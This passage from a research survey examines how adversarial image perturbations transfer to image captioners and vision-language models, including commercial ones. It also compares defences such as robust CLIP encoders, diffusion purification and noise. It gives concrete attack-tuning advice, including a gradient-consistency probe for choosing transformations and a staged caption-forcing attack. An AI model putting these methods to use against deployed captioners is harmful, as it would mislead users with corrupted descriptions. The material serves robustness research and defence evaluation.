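limit for a pixel = r · ε + (1 − r) · ε · (relevance of the pixel / average relevance)

With ε = 8/255 and the recommended r = 0.2, GDA may change a pixel with three times the average relevance by 1.6 + 19.2 = 20.8 levels, while the other attacks in the study may change it by only 8. When GDA has the same limit for every pixel, its advantage over VT-Attack, the earlier encoder attack, nearly disappears. It then succeeded on 48.8% of captions from LLaVA and 31.2% from Qwen2.5-VL, compared with 46.0% and 31.4% for VT-Attack.

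*Learning Transferable Perturbations for Image Captioning* also tests its losses separately on a copy of Show, Attend and Tell trained on different photographs. This model's CIDEr score on clean Flickr30k images was 47.2. The generator lowered it to 35.0 with the feature loss alone, 27.3 with the image-caption matching loss, 26.8 with the caption loss, and 22.4 with all three. The caption loss transferred better than the feature loss here, probably in part because the surrogate and victim had the same design, including the decoder.

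In these experiments, the choice of loss changed the results on captions more than diverse inputs did in the direct comparison. But the experiments use different captioners and measures, and none tests a good loss with and without resizing and padding. Retrieval results suggest that a good loss and input transformations can reinforce each other, as SA-AET and SIA did.

### Why the published scores don't form a ranking

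The measured strength of an attack depends on the set-up. SGA examples crafted on ALBEF lowered the CIDEr score of BLIP's captions on COCO by 17 points in Lu and colleagues' test and by 42 in Li and colleagues' test. The second test used a larger perturbation budget, 8/255 instead of 2/255, which could alone account for the 25-point difference. That difference is several times the gain from diverse inputs in the direct comparison.

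Results from different studies may not be fairly comparable even when the perturbation budget is the same and the victim models are similar. In its original study, VT-Attack lowered the CLIP score of LLaVA's captions from 31.9 to 20.3 at a budget of 8/255. In Zhang and colleagues' test at the same budget, it lowered the score only from 31.5 to 30.3. The original run used 1,000 steps and the later one used 100, and differences in the LLaVA version or image size may also have contributed.

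The choice of surrogate matters just as much. GDA succeeded on 55.4% of LLaVA's captions when the surrogate was CLIP's ViT-L/14, 36.6% with a smaller CLIP encoder, 34.2% with SigLIP and 19.6% with DINOv2, which was trained on images without text. LLaVA uses the same type of encoder as the first surrogate, so the 55.4% is closer to a gray-box result than to transfer between unrelated models.

Success rates also depend on the judge. Zhang and colleagues had four vision-language models judge 100 captions that LLaVA wrote for attacked images. Any two agreed on 84% to 98% of the captions, and all four agreed on 82. A difference of a few percentage points in success rate between papers that used different judges could therefore come from the judges alone. Judges and CLIP scores can also rank attacks differently. When Zhang and colleagues added the loss on nouns to GDA, the judge rejected more of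 LLaVA's captions, but the captions' CLIP similarity to the photographs rose slightly.

Differences in prompts can also affect measured success. A captioner asked for one sentence has to name the main subject, so one wrong noun can make the whole caption wrong. A long description may contain the same error among many correct details, and whether that counts as a success depends on the judge's instructions. A fair test of a transformation therefore has to compare attacks with and without it in the same study, using the same loss, perturbation budget, prompt, judge and number of gradient computations.

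### Commercial captioners

Evidence that such attacks work on commercial captioners ranges from single examples to success rates on hundreds of images, but none of it isolates the effect of resizing and padding. The generator in *Learning Transferable Perturbations for Image Captioning* made a Tencent service describe a puppy on the grass as a man on a path in the woods, even though the service wrote in Chinese and the surrogate was trained on English captions. The paper gives only this example, with no success rate, and the generator did not use diverse inputs.

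Zhang and colleagues report that at 8/255, GDA spoiled 16.6% of GPT-4o's captions and 13.2% of Gemini 2.0 Flash's, compared with 11.0% and 7.6% for VT-Attack. Doubling the average budget raised GDA's success on these models only to about 20%. The researchers don't say how many captions of clean images the judge rejected, so the weakest attack's 3.8% on GPT-4o may include captions the judge would have rejected anyway.

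They also tested a version of GDA with diverse inputs and three CLIP surrogates on GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-5.4. They added both at once, so the test can't show how much diverse inputs contributed. Attacking several surrogates is itself a strong way to improve transfer, at least on classifiers.

Li and colleagues report much higher rates for SADCA, including 78.6% on GPT-5 and 79.0% on Claude 4.5, but for a yes-or-no task rather than captioning. They showed each model an altered image and asked whether the image matched an altered caption. "No" is the correct answer if the changed word makes the caption false. GPT-5 already failed 23.9% of the time without an attack.

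Gains from transformations on retrieval may not carry over to commercial models. In the same test, adding SIA and 40 more steps to SGA raised its success on LLaVA from 17.6% to 27.3% and on Qwen3-VL from 47.0% to 62.8%. On GPT-5, success rose only from 50.7% to 52.2%, and on Gemini 2.0 it fell from 30.1% to 27.9%.

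## Why does input diversity help, and when does it hurt?

Input diversity probably helps because gradients from many views of an image depend less on details that only the surrogate responds to. But on classifiers trained to resist attacks, its random resizing usually makes transfer worse. Almost all the evidence comes from classification, with a little from image-text retrieval and none from captioning.

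### More views, less overfitting

Xie and colleagues compare input diversity to data augmentation, which suggests one explanation for why it helps. A perturbation that has to work on many views of an image cannot rely as much on how the surrogate responds to one exact arrangement of pixels.

If the analogy holds, DI-PGD images should keep their effect when someone resizes or shifts them afterwards. Zhang, Qiao and colleagues (2020), in *Defense-guided Transferable Adversarial Attacks*, tested this with 1,000 ImageNet photographs and Inception-v3. They shifted, scaled and rotated the finished images and measured the classification loss on the surrogate itself. The loss dropped sharply for I-FGSM images but changed slowly for images made with momentum and diverse inputs. The diverse-input images had the lowest loss before any transformation. They fit the surrogate less closely but survive more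 changes, as the analogy predicts. The test doesn't show that images fool a different network because they survive resizing.

Zhang and colleagues also note that a resizing step followed by a network is in effect a slightly different network, so attacking many views resembles attacking several surrogates at once. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) compared over a hundred transfer attacks on classifiers under common conditions. Its results suggest that views of a single network can provide at least as much variety as several real networks. DEM, which averages gradients over several copies of the image resized by different amounts, used a single ResNet-50 to fool a vision transformer (ViT) 48.2% of the time, compared with 32.2% for a momentum attack on four CNNs together, including the same ResNet-50. DEM also did better on the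 three other transformer-based victims. The four CNNs may share many peculiarities, which would limit what an attacker gains from combining them.

### A shared boundary

Xie and colleagues conjecture that adversarial images that survive small transformations transfer better to other networks because networks trained on the same data, such as ImageNet, may draw similar boundaries between classes. An image that stays adversarial under many small changes lies in a region on the wrong side of the surrogate's boundary, so it is more likely to be on the wrong side of another network's boundary if that boundary is only slightly displaced. A captioner has no fixed classes, but it has comparable boundaries at each position in the caption, where one token overtakes another as the most likely.

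They left the conjecture for later testing, and some results from the benchmark fit it. PGN is an attack that looks for broad, flat peaks of the loss. Images it crafted on ResNet-50 fooled the ViT 50.1% of the time, against 14.5% for momentum alone. PGN also needs extra gradient computations at every step, so flatness may not explain the whole improvement.

Neither the analogy nor the conjecture explains why diverse inputs would hurt. Xie and colleagues could not have seen this happen in their single-surrogate tests, because all four surrogates had ordinary training.

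### Less noise, but a different direction

Jiang and Chen offer a third explanation, in which input diversity can either help or hurt. They treat a surrogate's gradient as the sum of noise and a signal that also works on the victim. Averaging over transformed views reduces the variance from the noise, but resizing also changes the signal's direction, which introduces bias.

Suppose the signal has length 1 and the noise is at right angles to it. The alignment between gradient and signal is then 1/√(1 + noise²), where 1 is perfect. Suppose also that averaging ten views divides the noise by √10 and turns the signal by 18°, which multiplies the alignment by cos 18° = 0.95:

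| | Noisy surrogate | Steady surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| Noise in one gradient | 1 | 0.1 |
| Alignment without diverse inputs | 0.71 | 0.995 |
| Noise after averaging ten views | 0.32 | 0.03 |
| Alignment with diverse inputs | 0.91 | 0.95 |

The noisy surrogate gains much more from the averaging than it loses from the turn. The steady surrogate has almost no noise to remove, so it only loses. With m views and a turn whose cosine is c, the gain and the loss cancel when

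(signal / noise)² = (c² − 1/m) / (1 − c²)

Diverse inputs help here as long as the signal is less than about 2.9 times as long as the noise (a squared ratio of 8.2). Jiang and Chen prove a more general version in which resizing also changes the lengths of the signal and the noise. DI-PGD draws only one view per step, so any averaging has to happen across steps, for example through momentum.

### The Scissors Effect

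Adversarially trained classifiers are the natural place to look for steady gradients. Their training uses images altered by PGD, with the correct labels, so small changes in the pixels affect them less. Researchers call these models robust and already considered them strong surrogates.

Jiang and Chen kept the attack fixed and changed only the surrogate. They compared an ordinary ResNet-50 with a robust one on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, using momentum, ten steps of 2/255 and a budget of 16/255. They ran the attack without diverse inputs and with a transformation at every step (p = 1), and repeated the diverse-input runs five times with new random draws. These are the shares of images that each victim labelled wrongly:

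| Victim | Ordinary surrogate | With diverse inputs | Robust surrogate | With diverse inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 51.9% | 66.5% | 86.0% | 80.9% |
| ViT-B/16 | 34.9% | 49.2% | 82.3% | 75.5% |
| Swin-B | 40.9% | 54.1% | 68.6% | 55.5% |
| ConvNeXt-B | 48.3% | 64.6% | 66.9% | 50.7% |
| Average | 44.0% | 58.6% | 76.0% | 65.7% |

Diverse inputs raised the success rate by an average of 14.6 percentage points with the ordinary surrogate and lowered it by 10.3 with the robust one. As p rises, the two success curves move apart like scissor blades, which gives the effect its name. All eight differences were too large to be explained by the choice of photographs. The robust surrogate remained the better one even with diverse inputs, but using them by default would remove about half of its original lead over the best ordinary attack.

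That ranking depends on the perturbation budget. In a test at 4/255, the robust surrogate without diverse inputs reached 34.9%, while the ordinary one with them reached 47.1%. Attacks on captioners often use budgets this small, so a robust surrogate may be less useful for those attacks than the results at 16/255 suggest.

Jiang and Chen also varied how robust the surrogate was, using ResNet-50 models that differed only in the size of the perturbations during training. They used 500 photographs, three repetitions and two victims:

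| Perturbation in training | Swin-B, no diverse inputs | Swin-B, with diverse inputs | Change on Swin-B | Change on ViT-B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.2% | 54.2% | +13.0 | +16.0 |
| 0.5/255 | 88.4% | 82.9% | −5.5 | −0.7 |
| 1/255 | 86.0% | 79.1% | −6.9 | +0.1 |
| 2/255 | 78.4% | 65.9% | −12.5 | −5.7 |
| 4/255 | 62.2% | 51.3% | −10.9 | −7.4 |
| 8/255 | 44.4% | 37.8% | −6.6 | −9.7 |

Using a slightly robust source model more than doubled transfer to Swin-B, a far larger gain than diverse inputs gave with the ordinary model. Diverse inputs reduced transfer to Swin-B even at the smallest level of robustness, but the harm on ViT-B was clear only from a robustness level of 2/255.

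The pattern doesn't depend on ResNet-50 or on one training method. With diverse inputs, five robust surrogates from four training methods lost between 4.5 and 18.7 points on victims with different designs. The pattern also appeared in targeted attacks, although these rarely worked. On Swin-B, diverse inputs raised targeted success from 0.2% to 0.7% with the ordinary surrogate and lowered it from 2.7% to 1.8% with the robust one.

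More elaborate attacks have the same problem. Jiang and Chen added diverse inputs to ten existing attacks, including the block-based SIA and BSR. Transfer to Swin-B fell for all ten with the robust surrogate and rose for nine with the ordinary one, though many of the changes were small. The attacks overlap so much that Jiang and Chen count them as only four or five independent tests.

### Resizing does more harm than shifting

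To separate the effects of resizing and shifting, Jiang and Chen ran a factorial test, which tries every combination. They used two ordinary and four robust surrogates with three victims each, and the version that enlarges the image:

| Transformation | Ordinary surrogates | Robust surrogates |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.3% | 73.5% |
| Resizing only | 53.0% | 64.0% |
| Shifting only | 57.1% | 71.4% |
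| Both | 60.2% | 61.5% |

With robust surrogates, resizing made the attack 9.5 points worse without shifting and 9.9 points worse with it, an average of 9.7. Shifting made it 2.3 points worse on average, so resizing did about four times as much harm. With ordinary surrogates, shifting helped more than resizing. An attacker who doesn't know how a surrogate was trained could therefore shift the image without resizing it. In these tests, that kept most of the gain with ordinary surrogates and did little harm with robust ones.

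Resizing blends neighbouring pixels, which removes fine detail from the gradient. In an ordinary network much of that detail is noise, but a robust network's gradients are already smooth, so resizing may remove useful detail instead. Bicubic resizing, which preserves more detail than the usual bilinear method, cut the harm to the robust surrogate from 10.4 points to 5.1, which supports this reading.

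### Does the noise explanation hold up?

Jiang and Chen measured noise and bias directly by averaging the gradients of 20 transformed views and comparing the result with a single gradient on the untransformed image. The ratio in the second column compares squared lengths:

| Surrogate | Signal-to-noise ratio | Variance with diverse inputs (1 = unchanged) | Shift, relative to the gradient's length |
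|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet-50 | 1.0 | 0.057 | 0.93 |
| Ordinary ViT-B/16 | 10.1 | 0.516 | 0.90 |
| Robust ResNet-50, 4/255 | 37.3 | 1.384 | 0.92 |
| Robust ViT-B, 8/255 | 6,502 | 134.5 | 0.59 |
| Robust ResNet-50, 8/255 | 0.4 | 0.027 | 0.95 |

Diverse inputs reduced the variance on all six ordinary surrogates tested and increased it on eight of the nine robust ones. When a gradient has little noise to begin with, random resizing adds more noise than averaging removes. The shift was about the same size in both groups, so the difference between them comes mainly from the variance.

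By these measurements, the surrogate in the last row resembles an ordinary one and should have gained from diverse inputs, but it lost 6.6 points on Swin-B.

A more basic problem is that the simple model makes the wrong prediction for the ordinary ResNet-50. The example above assumed that resizing turns the signal by 18°, but the measured turn for this surrogate was about 67°. At that angle, the model predicts that diverse inputs should hurt, but the surrogate gained 14.6 points with them. Jiang and Chen therefore present the mechanism as a possible cause, not an established one.

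A likely weak point is the assumption that the surrogate's steady signal also points in the direction that works on the victim. Part of that signal may be specific to the surrogate, as in Yu and colleagues' tests with CLIP, and turning away from that part would help the attack on the victim.

Jiang and Chen tested this more directly by checking how often the surrogate's and victim's gradients have the same sign. With the ordinary ResNet-50, diverse inputs raised the share of pixel values where the signs match by about a quarter of a percentage point. With robust surrogates, the share fell by only about 0.02 points, which is too little to explain a loss of ten points or more. These figures are for the clean image, before the attack starts. Over all ten attack steps, average agreement rose for the surrogate-victim pairs where diverse inputs had helped and fell for those where they had hurt.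 This held for all eight pairs, but the link was weak for individual images.

### Testing a surrogate before the attack

Even without a settled explanation, an attacker can measure how steady a surrogate's gradients are. Jiang and Chen's probe compares the gradient on an image with the gradients on five copies to which they add random noise of at most 1/255:

consistency = (1/5) · Σₖ cos( ∇L(x), ∇L(x + noiseₖ) )

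The probe's value averages about 0.64 for the ordinary ResNet-50 and at least 0.98 for most robust ImageNet models. The rule switches diverse inputs off if the average over a batch of images exceeds 0.92, and otherwise uses p = 0.8. The probe requires no access to the victim model.

The researchers fixed the threshold and recorded their predictions before attacking with seven new ImageNet surrogates. The rule correctly predicted the direction of the effect for all seven, although one effect was too small to distinguish from zero. The rule fails for the robust ResNet-50 in the last row of the table above, whose consistency is only 0.80.

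The rule also did badly on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, where it was right for only 3 of 7 surrogates. The effect of diverse inputs there was only −0.1 to +1.5 points, so there was little to predict, and the reversal disappeared. Resizing may do less damage to these images because they measure only 32 by 32 pixels. The CIFAR-100 victims were also robust, which could explain the result equally well. On CIFAR-10, one robust surrogate lost 6.8 points on an ordinary victim and nothing on a robust one.

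Jiang and Chen warn that researchers who test a defence using a robust surrogate with diverse inputs left on will overestimate the defence. The warning is sound for ordinary victim models on ImageNet, but their data show that diverse inputs do little or no harm to the attack when the victim is also adversarially trained.

The probe also did no better than knowing how the surrogate was trained. Each method was right for 21 of the 27 combinations of model and dataset, so the probe is mainly useful when a model's origin is unknown. All the robust surrogates were trained to resist perturbations that limit how much each pixel can change, so the results may not extend to other kinds of robustness.

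### Comparing transformations fairly

Most rankings of input transformations come from tests with ordinary surrogates, and the Wang benchmark is no exception. It uses an ordinary ResNet-50, 1,000 images, a budget of 16/255 and ten steps, with momentum in every attack below. The published averages include the surrogate itself. Without it, these are the average success rates on seven other classifiers and five defended systems:

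| Attack | What it does to the image | Average success |
|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | Nothing | 33.1% |
| M-DI²-FGSM | Resizes and pads one copy | 45.6% |
| Admix | Mixes in other images | 53.0% |
| DEM | Resizes several copies by different amounts | 65.5% |
| SIA | Transforms each block differently | 68.8% |
| BSR | Shuffles and rotates blocks | 71.9% |
| OPS | Combines many transformations with random noise | 90.4% |

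Using several resized copies instead of one added 20 points, more than diverse inputs had added with a single copy. This fits the noise explanation. Wang and colleagues also conclude that a transformation makes each gradient more variable and that averaging over copies reduces the variation. DEM also uses a wider range of sizes, so averaging may not account for the whole gain.

Of the 15 methods listed after DEM, seven had a lower average. Wang and colleagues attribute this to unfair comparisons, since some papers left out strong earlier transformations or compared a new transformation only with attacks that change the gradient step. They recommend comparing attacks within one category and reporting how much computation each attack uses, because many recent methods gain strength by computing more gradients per step. All the attacks in the table ran for ten steps, but some computed more gradients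 than others, so part of OPS's lead may come from extra computation.

They also recommend saving the altered images as ordinary files before testing, and using the current weights for the ResNet models in torchvision, a standard software library. Stronger data augmentation has made the newer versions more robust. Given the Scissors Effect, the choice of weights could affect the gain from diverse inputs as well as the overall success rate, so two papers that both name "ResNet-50" as the surrogate may find different gains.

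Changing the victim can also reverse the ranking of two attacks. TIM, which smooths the gradient to imitate shifted images, did worse than plain momentum on Swin (19.0% against 28.1%) but much better on a defence that cleans the image with a diffusion model (32.3% against 13.3%).

### From classifiers to captioners

Diverse inputs seem to help when the surrogate is ordinary CLIP, the usual choice in attacks on captioners. Jiang and Chen measured a consistency of 0.72 for one version of CLIP, well below their threshold. When they used it to attack three robust CIFAR-10 classifiers, diverse inputs raised the share of wrong class labels, as predicted, but only by 0.5 or 0.6 points, for example from 13.9% to 14.5%.

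Researchers have also fine-tuned CLIP encoders to resist attacks. If the Scissors Effect extends to them, such an encoder should be a better surrogate than ordinary CLIP, and diverse inputs should make it worse. Mei and colleagues provide evidence for the first part, on image-text retrieval. They used VEAttack, their encoder attack without input transformations, with ALBEF as the victim:

| Attack | Surrogate | Wrong text found | Wrong image found |
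|---|---|---|---|
| VEAttack | Ordinary CLIP | 16.6% | 32.2% |
| SGA (several scales) | Ordinary CLIP | 22.4% | 34.6% |
| DRA | Ordinary CLIP | 27.8% | 42.8% |
| VEAttack | FARE, a robust CLIP | 35.4% | 48.8% |

Changing the encoder improved VEAttack enough for it to overtake two attacks designed for transfer. But Mei and colleagues didn't add diverse inputs to the attack on the robust encoder. Nobody seems to have tested that combination on captions, so the prediction that it would reduce transfer is inferred from results on class labels.

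It might fail for several reasons. An attack on an encoder usually uses the gradients of a feature loss, which may be more or less steady than those of a classification loss. FARE's training also differs from that of the classifiers Jiang and Chen studied. In the one direct comparison on captions, diverse inputs had only a small effect. An attacker can at least run the probe with the loss they intend to use, then compare p = 0 with p = 0.5 on a captioner not used to craft the images.

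## Which defences reduce the damage?

The best-tested defence for a captioning model is an image encoder trained on attacked images. When the perturbation budget is small, it blocks nearly all attempts to force a chosen caption. It also makes captions harder to degrade, although a strong attack at 4/255 still cuts the CIDEr score by more than half. Defences that clean or randomise the image often have better published results, but largely because the attacks used to test them were not designed to overcome them.

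### Training on attacked images

Adversarial training puts PGD inside the training loop. Mądry and colleagues write it as a min-max problem over the model's weights θ:

min over θ: average over (x, y) of [ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(θ; x + δ, y) ]

Adversarial training is a min-max problem in which the developer looks for weights that keep the loss low even under the perturbation that raises it most. At each training step, PGD alters a batch of images to raise the loss while the weights stay fixed. An ordinary update then changes the weights to lower the loss on the altered images. With ten PGD steps, this takes about eleven times as many forward and backward passes as ordinary training.

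If the loss were low for every permitted perturbation, no attack within the budget could succeed. But PGD finds a strong perturbation, not provably the worst one, so developers still have to test the trained model. In image classification, Mądry and colleagues' networks were 89% accurate on MNIST and 46% accurate on CIFAR-10 against the strongest attacks the team tried.

Training a whole captioner adversarially takes a lot of compute because every PGD step passes through the language model. Training only the encoder takes much less, and a single robust encoder can replace the original in every captioner that uses it.

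### TeCoA and FARE

TeCoA, a method by Mao and colleagues, fine-tunes CLIP as a classifier of ImageNet photographs. Write f for the image encoder, g for the text encoder and tₖ for the phrase "A photo of" followed by the name of class k. The score of class k is

sₖ = cos( f(x + δ), g(tₖ) )

and the loss is the usual negative log-probability of the correct class. The method is supervised, since it needs the labels.

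*Robust CLIP* (Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues, 2024) identifies two problems with using this encoder in a captioner. Training compares images only with the names of ImageNet classes, so features that matter for other content can change freely. The comparison uses cosine similarity, which ignores the length of the feature vector, but the captioner's language model receives the vector with its length unchanged.

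Their own method, FARE, uses neither labels nor text. It keeps a frozen copy f₀ of the original encoder and solves

min over f: average over x of [ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of ‖f(x + δ) − f₀(x)‖² ]

PGD searches for the perturbation that moves the new encoder's features furthest from the original encoder's features for the clean image, and training then reduces that distance. The clean image is also within the perturbation budget, so a low loss means that its features have barely changed too. The developer can then swap the new encoder into an existing captioner without retraining anything else.

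On 500 ImageNet photographs, an attack at 4/255 moved ordinary CLIP's features by an average squared distance of 904. For encoders trained at 4/255, the distance from the original features under attack was 82 with FARE and 335 with TeCoA. Even on clean images, the distance was 48 with FARE and 293 with TeCoA.

Fine-tuning took two passes through ImageNet with ten PGD steps per update, about 0.2% of the cost of training CLIP. These are the CIDEr scores of LLaVA-1.5-7B with each encoder, where the budget in brackets is the one used in training:

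| Encoder | COCO, clean | COCO, 2/255 | COCO, 4/255 | Flickr30k, clean | Flickr30k, 2/255 | Flickr30k, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 115.5 | 4.0 | 3.1 | 77.5 | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| TeCoA (2/255) | 98.4 | 44.2 | 30.3 | 57.1 | 23.2 | 15.3 |
| FARE (2/255) | 109.9 | 53.6 | 31.0 | 71.1 | 29.5 | 17.5 |
| TeCoA (4/255) | 88.3 | 50.9 | 35.3 | 48.6 | 27.9 | 19.5 |
| FARE (4/255) | 102.4 | 57.1 | 40.9 | 61.6 | 31.4 | 22.8 |

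FARE did better than TeCoA in every column at the same training budget. The more robust FARE encoder lowered the clean score by 11% on COCO and 21% on Flickr30k, while the milder one lowered it by 5% on COCO and 8% on Flickr30k. On OpenFlamingo, the more robust version raised the COCO score under attack at 4/255 from 1.1 to 22.8 and lowered the clean score from 79.7 to 74.1.

With the more robust FARE encoder, LLaVA also got worse at tasks that CIDEr doesn't measure. Its F1 score (which penalises both missed and invented objects) fell from 84.5 to 76.3 on a test that asks whether a named object is in the picture. Its accuracy on questions about text in images fell from 37.1% to 27.6%.

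The TeCoA and FARE encoders protect much better against targeted attacks. Schlarmann and colleagues tried to force six captions, such as "Sell your stocks. Financial markets are crashing", on 25 images each, using 10,000 APGD iterations. With ordinary CLIP, the attack succeeded every time, even at 2/255. With either encoder trained at 4/255, it failed on all 150 attempts at both 2/255 and 4/255. With the FARE encoder trained at 2/255, it succeeded on 2% of attempts at 4/255. Even when the attack fails, the caption can still be wrong. With TeCoA, an attacked picture of a yellow train was captioned "A yellow bus is parked at a gas station".

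### An attack that tries every reference caption

The untargeted scores in the table come from an attack that Schlarmann and colleagues designed to be both stronger and faster than earlier ones. CIDEr counts all five human captions, so the attack tries each in turn:

1. Run 100 APGD iterations against one human caption, in fast 16-bit arithmetic.
2. Score the new caption, and stop attacking the image if its CIDEr is below 10 on COCO or 2 on Flickr30k.
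3. Repeat with the next human caption until all five have had a turn.
4. For images that still score too well, start from the most damaging perturbation so far and attack again in slower 32-bit arithmetic, using the human caption that produced it.

The thresholds are below 10% of LLaVA's clean scores, so the expensive last stage only has to deal with the images that resist. Schlarmann and colleagues compared this with the earlier single attack by Schlarmann and Hein, on 200 COCO images and OpenFlamingo:

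| Attack | CLIP, 2/255 | CLIP, 4/255 | FARE, 2/255 | FARE, 4/255 | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single | 5.7 | 2.9 | 67.9 | 55.6 | 5 h 8 min |
| Staged | 1.3 | 1.1 | 30.4 | 21.7 | 40 min |

Either attack would lead to the same conclusion about ordinary CLIP, but the single attack makes FARE look more than twice as good a defence as it is. Weak attacks distort results most on defended models, whose robustness is in question.

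### Robust encoders from larger datasets

FARE learns robustness in a short fine-tuning run on ImageNet. Malik and colleagues instead built LLaVA around AdvXL encoders, which had undergone adversarial training on web-scale collections of images with text. They trained the connector and language model to work with the new features, so this is not a simple swap. These are CIDEr scores on COCO:

| Encoder | Clean | APGD, 8/255 | Staged attack, 8/255 |
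|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 121.3 | 6.3 | 1.6 |
| FARE (4/255) | 108.7 | 48.6 | 17.9 |
| AdvXL-H, then fine-tuned on ImageNet labels | 106.3 | 70.9 | 43.9 |
| AdvXL-H, images and text only | 122.7 | 87.8 | 57.2 |
| AdvXL-L, images and text only | 120.3 | 81.0 | 53.1 |

The AdvXL-L encoder has the same architecture as CLIP's ViT-L/14. It scored three times as high as FARE under the staged attack and lost almost nothing on clean COCO images, though it still lost about 7 points on clean Flickr30k images. The two AdvXL-H rows show that fine-tuning on class labels made the encoder worse for captioning, with or without an attack. Targeted attacks largely succeeded again on FARE at 8/255, twice the perturbation limit used in its training, but the AdvXL-L version suppressed them.

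Malik and colleagues also tried adversarial training of the language model and connector, with three PGD steps per update. This failed with ordinary CLIP features. The average clean CIDEr over COCO and Flickr30k fell from 100.3 to 54.8, and the staged attack still reduced the score to zero. With the AdvXL-L encoder, the average under attack rose from 41.6 to 43.5, but the clean average fell by 4 points. Updating the encoder during this stage lowered the average under attack to 35.1. Nearly all the protection therefore comes from the encoder, which is consistent with the success of attacks that use only the encoder.

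Refinements to fine-tuning have added much less. *Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model* (2026) reports an average caption CIDEr 8.0 points above TeCoA's but only 1.8 above FARE's at 8/255. *Unifying Adversarially Robust Model Experts in Vision-Language Models* (2026) combines TeCoA and FARE, and finds that TeCoA does better on ImageNet and FARE does better on other data.

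### Cleaning or randomising the image

A developer can also change each image before it reaches the encoder, without modifying the captioner. The random resizing and padding in DI-PGD come from a defence of this kind.

If a perturbation spoils the caption on a share q of the random views, the defended captioner fails with probability q each time it processes the image. Plain PGD uses a single view, so q may be small. An attacker who knows the defence can use EOT to raise the average loss over many views, which increases q. On class labels, this reduced the accuracy of the original defence to zero. The defence still forces the attacker to compute more gradients, and it may stop attackers who don't know about it. But even a moderate q produces many wrong captions when a picture spreads online. With q = 0.2, about 200 of 1,000 people who ask for a caption get a wrong one.

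The tests on captions use compression, denoising or noise instead of resizing. Fu, Wu and colleagues (2025) propose DiffCAP in *Diffusion-based Cumulative Adversarial Purification for Vision Language Models*. DiffCAP adds random noise to the image in small steps until the CLIP features hardly change between steps (a cosine similarity of at least 0.96). A diffusion model, trained to turn noise into images, then removes the noise and, ideally, the perturbation with it. An older method, DiffPure, always adds the same amount of noise.

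In their main test, the attacker crafted images on the undefended captioner and didn't know about the cleaning step. FARE's published scores come from attacks on FARE itself, which makes a direct comparison unfair. Schlarmann and colleagues also ran images crafted on the undefended captioner through FARE, and those scores belong beside DiffCAP's. The table gives CIDEr on COCO for LLaVA-1.5-7B at 4/255:

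| Defence | Clean | Attacker ignores the defence | Attacker optimises through it |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 115.5 | 3.1 | – |
| Learned JPEG compression | 113.3 | 77.2 | – |
| DiffPure | 106.5 | 105.0 | – |
| CLIPure | 115.1 | 3.4 | – |
| DiffCAP | 120.4 | 116.9 | – |
| FARE (2/255) | 109.9 | 115.5 | 31.0 |
| FARE (4/255) | 102.4 | 105.3 | 40.9 |

FARE does about as well as the diffusion methods against an attacker who ignores the defence. Its attacked scores can be higher than its clean scores because the clean scores cover more images. CLIPure fails because it cleans only CLIP's class token, while LLaVA's language model uses the patch tokens.

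Denoising also removes real detail. DiffPure lowered LLaVA's clean score on Flickr30k from 77.5 to 65.5 and its accuracy on questions about text in images from 37.1% to 20.9%. DiffCAP lowered that accuracy less, to 28.3%.

Fu and colleagues also tested DiffCAP against attackers who know about it, with perturbations of up to 8/255. These attackers replace the gradient of the cleaning step with an approximation (BPDA), and in some runs they also average over random draws. OpenFlamingo's COCO score fell from 92.4 on clean images to 79.9 with BPDA alone and 83.4 with BPDA and averaging. LLaVA's score fell from 122.2 to 115.9 and 114.9, respectively.

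These small drops are less impressive because there are signs that the attacks were weak. Averaging should help against a random defence, but it weakened the attack on OpenFlamingo. The adapted attacks reduced the undefended OpenFlamingo's score only to 27.1 and 29.2, while plain APGD reduced it to 4.7. Images optimised to survive cleaning may be less effective against an undefended model, but such a large gap suggests that the search was poor.

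Malik and colleagues tested a simpler defence, adding uniform or Gaussian noise to the image before captioning. This raised ordinary LLaVA's performance under attack from near zero to roughly the level of robust models, with little loss on clean images. The gain held against a staged attack that averaged over noisy copies, but not against attackers with full knowledge of the defence. Malik and colleagues therefore recommend noise only as a practical measure against attackers who lack that knowledge.

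They attribute the gain to how fragile the attacked features are. On ordinary CLIP, noise raised the cosine similarity between the features of attacked and clean images from 0.53 to 0.71. On their robust model, the similarity was already about 0.95 without noise, so there was little room for improvement.

A system can refuse suspicious images instead of repairing them. *VALD* (2026) tests a detector on captions from LLaVA, MiniGPT and Qwen3-VL. The attacks use their standard set-ups and include Zhao and colleagues' image-to-image method. This test does not show whether an attacker could fool the captioner and the detector at once.

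### Paying less attention to function words

Some recent defences work on the text side of the model. In *Pay Less Attention to Function Words for Free Robustness of Vision-Language Models*, Tian, Lin and colleagues (2025) suspect that attacks exploit function words, such as "the" and "of", which are frequent but carry little meaning. Their method applies to models in which text tokens gather information from image patches through attention layers. It computes this attention twice, once for the whole text and once for the function words alone, and subtracts the second result from the first. Developers then fine-tune the model with the subtraction in place.

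The researchers tested the method on image-text retrieval and on locating objects in pictures, not on captions. They attacked with PGD, APGD and an adapted version of APGD that hides function words from the attack. The table shows how often targeted attacks succeeded in text-to-image retrieval on Flickr30k at 4/255:

| Model | PGD | APGD | Adapted APGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP | 61.2% | 86.4% | 71.3% |
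| BLIP with the defence | 15.9% | 28.4% | 60.6% |
| TCL | 37.7% | 81.1% | 81.6% |
| TCL with the defence | 30.4% | 58.6% | 86.2% |

The defence lowered clean retrieval accuracy by less than one percentage point. But most of its benefit on BLIP disappeared under the adapted attack, and on TCL that attack succeeded more often with the defence than without it. Against untargeted attacks, Tian and colleagues tested the method only as an addition to TeCoA and FARE. Adding it to FARE on BLIP lowered PGD's average success rate at 4/255 from 90.4% to 90.0%.

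They expect the method to extend easily to models such as LLaVA and Qwen, though they haven't tried it. The benefit could be quite different for a captioner, because it writes most of its function words itself instead of receiving them in a query.

### Asking the question in several ways

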